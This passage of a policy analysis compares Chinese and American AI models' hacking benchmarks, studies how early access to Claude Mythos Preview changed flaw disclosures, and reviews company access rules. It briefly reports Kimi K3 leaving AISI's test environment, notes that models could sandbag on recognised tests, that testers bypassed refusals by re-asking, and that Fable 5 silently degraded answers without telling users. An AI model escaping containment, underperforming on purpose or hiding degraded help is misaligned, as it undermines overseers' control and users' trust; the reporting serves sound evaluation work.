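| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row does not quite fit the summary, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best American models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than exercises. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The exercises are limited too, because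 only eight of the 70 were at expert level, where a restricted model should matter most.

CAISI's separate tests also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. Across all subjects, CAISI found it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Other estimates are similar. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the general American lead at six to nine months.

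These figures all measure the age of the American model that a Chinese one has caught up with, not how long it takes to catch up with Mythos Preview. Adding four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between August and November 2026, but this assumes that rivals can copy an unusually large jump as fast as ordinary progress, an assumption AISI warned against. GLM-5.2 appeared ten weeks after Mythos Preview and scored less than half as much on ExploitBench, so Mythos Preview still led in exploit building at that point.

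### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the top of the scale, where Kimi K3 never built an exploit that let it run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

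On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Its average was about the same as that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, just over three months after the announcement of the first model to do so. By that measure the gap is much smaller. The average is a better measure of reliability, but an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed, at least if the failures set off no alarm. Kimi K3 also left AISI's test environment during testing, although Ding and Anderson note that it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

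Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and published its own comparison with Claude Mythos 5. The reporters Baptista and Chen stressed that nobody had independently verified the results. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. In the extra four hours, Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was close to its limit.

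That 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but this doesn't establish that China closed the gap in four months. The two testers may have run ExploitBench differently, and differences in setup change the score. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment published about two weeks later.

Outsiders' results for GLM-5.3 point in different directions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* collected three of them:

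- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.
- Anthropic reported that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

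Anthropic's result is the best evidence that the lead in exploit building has nearly disappeared. It weakens the case for restricting Mythos, though it supports Anthropic's argument that Chinese laboratories are dangerous. Irregular's result shows a much larger gap in attacks with many dependent steps, but partly because Astra is a newer model than Mythos Preview. The two tests also measure different abilities, since a model can be nearly as good at single exploits and still fail to coordinate a long operation.

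### The claims that a Chinese model had matched Mythos

According to headlines in late June 2026, GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos. Mallett (2026) wrote in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that China had "finally caught up", but the claim was only about finding flaws, and the article did not name a test. Sivesind (2026) traced the same conclusion in *Alert* to reporting by the Wall Street Journal and a test by Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code.

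Semgrep's test was much narrower than the headlines suggested. It covered one kind of flaw, in which a web application fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. Cyber Security News reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32–37%. The score, known as F1, combines the share of real flaws that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so 39% is a modest result. The test did not compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos, and the score did not measure whether a model could exploit the flaws it found.

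A second company, Graphistry, tested the model on security investigations. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that both companies found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models. The result is useful to defenders who want a cheap tool, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 directly with Mythos Preview in July, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on both of its cyber tests.

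Other tests may explain why the headlines and the government results differed. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did best on short, self-contained tasks. A Lawfare article described a similar pattern in Kimi 2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, which was competitive on structured tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws.

In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) similarly reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 old software flaws. Z.ai's figures also put it slightly ahead of Mythos 5, at 84.5% to 83.8%. But CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks it to make the program crash, so it doesn't test whether the model can find flaws unaided or carry out a complete attack. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have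 practically reached the highest achievable score, in which case a stronger model would score about the same.

### Reproducing Mythos's published finds

If small, freely available models could find the flaws that Mythos Preview found, restricting it would protect very little. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This supports the view that the ability to find them was less rare than the announcement implied. However, recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it, because the tester already knows that it exists and roughly where to look. AISLE's claim also doesn't cover building exploits, which Mythos Preview did.

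The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provide better evidence because they ran a fresh search. In code that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so the result may not apply to neglected software, where more flaws remain.

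Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain. Partners with access to the model found many more flaws after April, but they also had far more money to spend on searching, and older models might have found some of the same flaws on an equal budget. No public test of finding flaws in source code is hard enough to distinguish the best models. Part of the advantage may come from sorting real flaws from false alarms, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves human reviewers time.

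Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore probably delayed attackers by several months if they needed working exploits. It did much less to stop anyone from using an older or open model to search for flaws.

### Defended networks, hidden models and larger budgets

AISI's ranges have no security staff watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected systems once it has access, but AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones. Good defences might make the American lead irrelevant by stopping both countries' models, or more valuable by stopping only the weaker ones.

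Public tests also miss models that a developer or government keeps private. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that Chinese laboratories may well have very good private models. The same is true of American laboratories. If a restriction is aimed at Chinese intelligence, the relevant substitute is the best private Chinese model, and the measured lag is at best an upper limit on how far behind that model is. Public test results are more useful for judging a restriction aimed at petty criminals.

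A model's score may also understate its ability. A model could underperform deliberately if it recognised a test, and the score alone would not reveal this. Refusals can also lower scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's exercises, but the testers got round this by asking again. Low scores will become harder to interpret now that some Chinese developers are removing offensive functions before release. Memorisation, by contrast, can raise scores. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reported that Irregular had tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws and found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined.

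Results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for and on the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a larger budget, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the spending limit. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker can spend as long as he likes on that tuning.

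Price matters for the same reason. One full run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

The government testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, which members of the public cannot do. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI checked its safeguards. An attacker without approved access may therefore get more help from this Chinese model than from a stronger American one with its safeguards on, even though the Chinese model tested several months behind.

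## A natural experiment: what firms did with early access

A model's high score in a test does not guarantee that software companies using it will make safer products. The launch of Mythos Preview made it possible to check, because some software makers had the model from the spring of 2026 while Chinese and Russian ones could not get it. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London compares these groups in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026). Economists call this a natural experiment because nobody arranged the difference in access for research.

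### The firms and the comparison

A flaw that a company or researcher makes public normally gets a number in an international register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry gives the affected firm, the publication date and sometimes the finder. Mosk used all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. To see which flaws attackers had used, he checked two catalogues, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a larger one from the security firm VulnCheck.

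The 13 members of the group with access are IBM, which joined in May, and the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Mosk also tried adding nine Russian firms, but they contributed only ten flaws in the year he studied, too few to conclude much about Russia. A further comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. This comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic extended access to about 150 unnamed organisations on 2 June.

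The main period runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the April launch. Some partners were already using the model in March, which makes February the last month without it. For each firm and month, Mosk estimates

log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × access + ε

where N is the number of flaws the firm published that month. The term α captures each firm's usual level, so it doesn't matter that Microsoft is much bigger than Tenda. The term δ captures whatever affected all firms in that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. "Access" is 1 for partners once they have the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access. This is the effect of the model only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate.

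### How much disclosures rose

The main estimate of β is 0.784, so the partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws per firm per month, from a baseline of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of easier cases that a crash reveals.

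Mosk repeated the calculation in several ways. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

| Version of the comparison | Change in the partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| A method that counts flaws directly, giving large firms more weight | +211% |
| Allowing the partners their own growth trend since January 2024 | +99% |
| Against only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | about +90% |
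| Separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretending that the launch happened a year earlier | −3%, not significant |

Anthropic chose the partners itself, so they may have diverged from other firms even without access, for instance because large American firms adopted AI tools earlier. Mosk replies that the two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access and that the imaginary launch had no effect. With only 13 partners, a single firm could distort the average, but the rise stayed at about 100% or more whichever firm was left out. A test designed for small groups gave a p-value of 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

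The estimate that separates out Opus 4.6 matters most for judging Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic released that model to the public in February, but its terms barred Chinese firms from all its models. Once Mosk accounts for that release, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to 63%, with a separate rise of 57% from February. The split is rough because partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so the February figure probably includes some of its effect. Still, much of the gap between the partners and the Chinese firms may come from the older ban on Chinese customers rather than the decision to restrict Mythos Preview.

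The 40% estimate is probably too low. It covers only the first two months, and the effect grew later. Some of the comparison firms also had the model. At the launch, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 further organisations without naming them. In its first progress report on the programme, in May, it described Cloudflare as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs, but Mosk counts Cloudflare among the 26 firms without access.

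### New finds, old reports and other AI tools

A firm could publish more flaws by clearing a backlog. Mosk checks this by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. For the partners, the median wait fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. The shorter wait is hard to reconcile with a cleared backlog, but it doesn't prove faster repairs, because a firm may reserve the number only when its fix is ready.

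The best evidence for Mythos Preview's effect is who found the flaws. Before access, the average partner published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, even though independent researchers did not have the model. Outsiders contributed more of the increase than the partners' own teams did.

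Other AI tools probably explain part of this. VulnCheck (2026) noticed that the reports it received improved over the months around the launch, after many poor AI-generated ones early on. Disclosures were also growing before April. TechInformed (2026) reported figures from the US standards agency NIST showing that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. This growth cancels out in Mosk's comparison if it affects everyone equally, but bug hunters with new tools may prefer searching Windows or Chrome to searching a cheap router. OpenAI also began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders in May. The 120% is therefore best read as the effect of access to American AI tools in general, with Mythos Preview accounting for a large part.

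The study is also a single-author preprint, and it required many judgements about which firm each flaw belongs to. One rule removed 3,036 entries from Microsoft's total, mostly flaws in other companies' programs that run on Windows. Mosk documents these rules at length, which will help anyone repeating the work.

### Counts from Epoch AI and Anthropic

Epoch AI counts severe flaws published by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the Linux project. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June total at about 1,500, more than three and a half times the previous record. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) put June at around 1,550 and July at around 2,500, compared with a revised record of about 490 before the launch. These counts agree with Mosk on the direction and timing, but Epoch AI has no comparison group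 and notes that people may simply have become more interested in looking for bugs.

Oracle's case shows how hard it is to tell what caused an increase. Oracle was not a launch partner, yet in Mosk's figures it rose from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 a month between June and September, more than any partner. It may have received Mythos Preview in the June expansion or earlier, or it may have done much of this work with other tools. Oracle also publishes many of its fixes in quarterly batches, so a single month's total can mislead.

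In May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate is much smaller, at about 470 additional disclosures a month across 13 firms, but it counts only published flaws. Developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so most of the 10,000 were not yet public, and some may never be. Cloudflare rated 400 of its 2,000 bugs high or critical, yet it published no flaws in April or May and about one a month after that, probably because many of the bugs were in systems that only Cloudflare runs.

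Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000 flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details, and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is better documented. Outside security firms and Anthropic assessed 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers had put 51.3% there. The flaws in such totals are therefore mostly real, but fewer are severe than Claude's ratings suggest.

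### Whether repairs kept up

Finding more flaws helps users only if someone fixes them. Mosk measures fixing times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and logs the date. Mosk finds no slowdown among the partners relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out one of more than about 13%. Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat, which package other people's software for users, also kept shipping fixes for the partners' flaws within a median of one day. But both measures mostly cover flaws that vendors have already fixed or published, so they could miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

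Anthropic's open-source scan has produced such a backlog of unpatched flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, most of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later, when the company could no longer say, as it could in May, that it was early in the 90-day period.

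The true record may be somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many of the reports were duplicates. But several maintainers told Anthropic they lacked capacity, and some asked it to send fewer reports. Large companies can assign paid staff to their own code, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The defenders who gained most from early access were therefore those who already had the staff to use it.

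### Where the outside researchers went

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay independent researchers for each flaw they report. These researchers now had to compete with the partners' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were just as likely to remain active, so they had moved their search to software that the model had not yet reached.

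The 57% fall amounts to only about one fewer flaw reported every two years by each of the 981 researchers who had concentrated on the partners' code. Their reports on that code had already been gradually declining during 2025, so access may not explain the whole fall. The partners didn't run short of outside help, because newcomers with no credits in 2024 sent in far more reports than the established researchers took elsewhere.

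### What happened to attacks

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so early access could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk estimates that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms.

A fall of that size doesn't require fewer attacks. Suppose the partners publish 100 flaws and attackers exploit 1.4 of them on average. If the partners then publish 250 and attackers still exploit 1.4, the share exploited falls by 60%, from 1.4% to 0.56%.

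The counts suggest that this is what happened. Both before and after the launch, the partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. In the formal test, Mosk compares the partners with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, because exploitation of Chinese products comes to light a median of 175 days after publication. He finds no significant change in the number of exploited flaws and calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

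The counts are too small to show much more. For exploitation within three months, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Mosk says the data rule out a doubling, but the interval for his less precise one-month estimate includes a doubling. The study therefore offers no evidence that the extra disclosures caused or prevented attacks.

Most of the fall in the share came from zero-days, flaws already under attack when published. The probability that a partner's flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to large non-Chinese ones, so the extra flaws were mostly ones attackers had not been using. But companies often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas a model that scans code finds flaws whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Adding many scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share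 almost automatically too.

If the partners are closing holes that attackers would otherwise have found, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not fallen by the end of the study. Mosk expects a delay, because attackers had largely developed the zero-days of April to September before the launch. The partners publish only about four zero-days a month, so even a large improvement would take a long time to detect.

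The extra flaws could still do harm. Researchers published demonstration exploits for about two thirds more of the partners' flaws, roughly matching the rise in disclosures, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. Attackers may have ignored most of the new flaws because they can pursue only a limited number at once. Users who never install the patches remain exposed to all of them, and Mosk has no data on how many users installed the patches.

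### China's reporting rules

Chinese firms disclose flaws under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued them jointly (Duan and Xie, 2021). Article 7 requires vendors to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record. SESEC says the ministry's database then forwards the reports to other state cyber centres. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry, and they may not share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor.

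Critics fear that the state uses these reports for hacking. According to B2B Cyber Security, a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that China controls several hacker groups and could immediately use the information for attacks. The notes to a Lawfare podcast with Dakota Cary and Kristin del Rosso, who wrote the report, describe the rules as supporting a stockpile of flaws for offensive use.

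The rules matter for Mosk's comparison because public records contain only what Chinese firms and researchers could publish. If Beijing had tightened them after April, Chinese totals would have fallen and the partners would have looked better than they were. But Mosk finds that flaws published by Chinese vendors themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and those published through independent bodies from 99 to 123. More independent researchers also received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products, which would be surprising if publication had become harder.

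An unchanged rule can still distort the comparison. If Chinese firms found more flaws with their own AI models and the state held back a growing share of them, the public count would miss part of the increase. Mosk acknowledges that no public data can reveal flaws that never reached a database. A revised Cybersecurity Law also took effect in January 2026, but the changes Jin (2026) describes in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* concern support for AI and legal penalties rather than the reporting of flaws.

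### Which countries' software became safer

Early access helped the partners find and publish more flaws, including serious ones, without slowing the repairs that Mosk could measure. If the test is whether defenders get help, this supports the safety reading. But the excluded firms did not get that help, so the gap between them and the partners widened. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it divides access to a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, although a private company imposed it.

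The resulting gap is between software makers and does not neatly follow national borders. A hospital in Beijing that uses Windows can install the same patches as one in Boston, while a household in Texas with a Chinese router depends on a manufacturer that never had access to the model. When attackers exploit flaws in Chinese products, they mostly target routers and cameras, which they link into large networks of infected devices. Leaving these products out of the programme therefore puts other people at some risk too, including those in countries whose own firms have access.

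China's reporting rules do give a safety reason to exclude its firms. If Huawei used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own products, it would have to tell the ministry within two days, possibly long before customers had a fix. This would be true even of a Chinese company that would never misuse the model. Anthropic could still help such a company without giving it access, by reporting flaws to it as it already does for open-source maintainers who don't have the model. The ministry would learn about those flaws too, but nobody in China could use the model on a target they chose.

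## Company decisions: who got access and who gained

Anthropic chose the firms that Mosk compared with their excluded rivals, and OpenAI has since made similar choices about access to its own models. Both companies have published admission rules and some of their reasons. The rules on hacking functions are mostly based on the risk of misuse, which fits the safety explanation. Anthropic's rules on ownership and AI research go further and also protect its lead.

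### The members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named twelve launch partners on 7 April 2026: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name also got access. About 150 more, in over 15 countries, joined on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access.

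The list is easy to defend on safety grounds, since a flaw in Windows or the Linux kernel exposes a large share of the world's computers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms not on the list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access because the best models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry. Approval can also attract press coverage, as when *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported one security company's acceptance into Anthropic's vetting programme.

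Since June, approved users have paid the same list prices for Anthropic's restricted Mythos models as the public has paid for its Fable models. If Anthropic were selling scarcity, approved users should pay more. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. After the free credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, the same as the public Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The November versions of both models cost $8 and $40 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the price of the restricted model fell by 68% in seven months. Restriction may still bring in business, since a company that moves its security work to Mythos may buy other services too.

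Helping defenders cost Anthropic less than the announced amounts. A company values credits at its own list prices but pays only for the computing, so the promised $100 million in credits costs Anthropic less than that in cash. The same applies to the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source developers, which ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported in August.

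### Applying for access

Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. Anthropic's vetting scheme previously had one tier, which covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, all of which include Mythos 5.2. The table shows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
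|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

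An independent researcher with a paid subscription, a passport and a phone can apply for the lowest tier. This is much closer to Ee and colleagues' Manage Access scheme than to April's short list. For the higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and stronger logins. The requirements get stricter as the damage an impostor could do increases, which is consistent with a safety measure.

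The reasons for refusing an applicant also concern misuse more than competition. In the October text of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capability or force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, with no exception for American ones. A company interested only in its country's advantage would probably welcome such customers. However, the US government helps to review every new application for the top tier, so whether a foreign electricity company gets that access depends partly on Washington.

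Early partners have kept an advantage under the new rules. Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new review for current models. Newcomers have to show that they are authorised to test systems such as flight software, and explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic says most critical infrastructure organisations doing defensive work don't need the top tier, so many early partners may not need it either. The company may only have wanted to let them keep functions they were already using. Even so, its choice of partners in April affects which companies have the fewest restrictions now.

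The rules matter commercially because approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it sells, and for now Anthropic accepts applications for products only if customers can't instruct the model directly. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, lets business customers use Mythos 5.2 even if they are outside the cyber programme. This is defensible on safety grounds, since a tool that scans code and tracks repairs is harder to misuse than a model that takes any instruction. But Anthropic now decides which competing scanners may use the same model as its own.

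Approved users increasingly get a looser filter, and less often a much better model. In October, Anthropic called Opus 5.5, which it also sells to the public with filters, its most capable cyber model yet. The next month, it tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, though both models may have memorized some of the flaws during training. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security reported a larger improvement on new flaws, with Mythos 5.2 roughly doubling its predecessor's discovery figures in scans of the Firefox browser.

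### Excluding companies by ownership

Anthropic's ban of September 2025 applies to any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or another region where Anthropic doesn't sell. Its security reason was that such companies face "legal requirements that can compel them to share data" and to cooperate with intelligence services. Its competitive reason was that they could use Claude to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the US and its allies. Anthropic added that responsible developers should ensure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests".

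The ban predates Mythos Preview by seven months and covers every Claude product, so a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore may not use Claude even to answer guests' emails. If Anthropic were worried only about hacking, it could have withheld the hacking functions and sold the rest, as it later did with Fable 5. A total ban is easier to enforce, because an account opened for emails can also be used to study code. But such a broad ban makes more sense if Anthropic also wants to slow Chinese AI development. In the same statement, Anthropic calls for strong export controls to stop authoritarian countries from developing the most advanced AI where it could threaten national security.

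### Fable 5's limits on building AI models

The clearest case of a restriction that goes beyond hacking is Fable 5's limit on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic left this limit out of its launch announcement and disclosed it only in the system card, a long technical document on the model's abilities and risks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explained how the limit worked. The limit applied to requests for help with pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), the computer systems used for training, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less useful and gave the user no sign that it had done so. It altered the user's prompt, made small changes to the model's parameters, or added steering vectors, which are numbers that push the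 model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

AI researchers objected immediately, including safety researchers who usually defend Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) quoted Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was saying it trusted nobody else to do AI research. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model was degrading the firm's work on running AI models on graphics chips. Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limit visible, but kept it. According to its revised system card, Anthropic replaced the hidden weakening with a switch to an Opus model, the same method it uses for hacking requests.

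Experts expected the limit to hurt Chinese laboratories. In *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, Shen (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that they might find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with the model. But Anthropic had already barred Chinese firms, which could reach Claude only through workarounds. The only rule-abiding customers the limit affects are therefore non-Chinese ones, including American start-ups and universities.

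Andrew Ng, who led the Google Brain research team in its early years, made this objection in June. He accepted the limits on hacking and bioweapons, but argued that Anthropic was using safety to hinder potential competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding its customers to use its tools to write competing software. He also pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from research that others published freely, including Google's work on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought such rule changes would lead businesses and governments to look for AI that nobody else could switch off.

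Anthropic's apology addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about competition. Anthropic's earlier argument about distillation, that someone could release a copy of Fable 5 without the safeguards, doesn't justify refusing to help a researcher design a new training method. The reason for that limit has to be that faster AI development is itself dangerous, and in November the company took this idea further. Help Net Security reported that while training Fable 5.2, Anthropic kept skills that could accelerate AI development at roughly the level of Opus 5.5. These included writing faster code for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models.

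Approved defenders get the same weakened research skills, because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model and approval under the cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards. The limit on research skills is therefore not meant to keep hacking tools away from unverified users.

Anthropic's limit on access looks competitive because the company uses stronger models for its own research than it sells. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR also estimated, for a newer model that Anthropic has not released, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. If faster AI research is dangerous, Anthropic's own acceleration is dangerous too, unless one believes that everybody is safer with Anthropic ahead. Anthropic's safety argument,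 which Ng found hollow, depends on that belief.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Gemini 4

OpenAI first restricted access to a looser filter, in GPT-5.5-Cyber. It now restricts access to a separate, stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, this model is better than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks, even those that Astra's safeguards allow. Unapproved customers now lack access to a more capable model, as well as permission to use certain functions.

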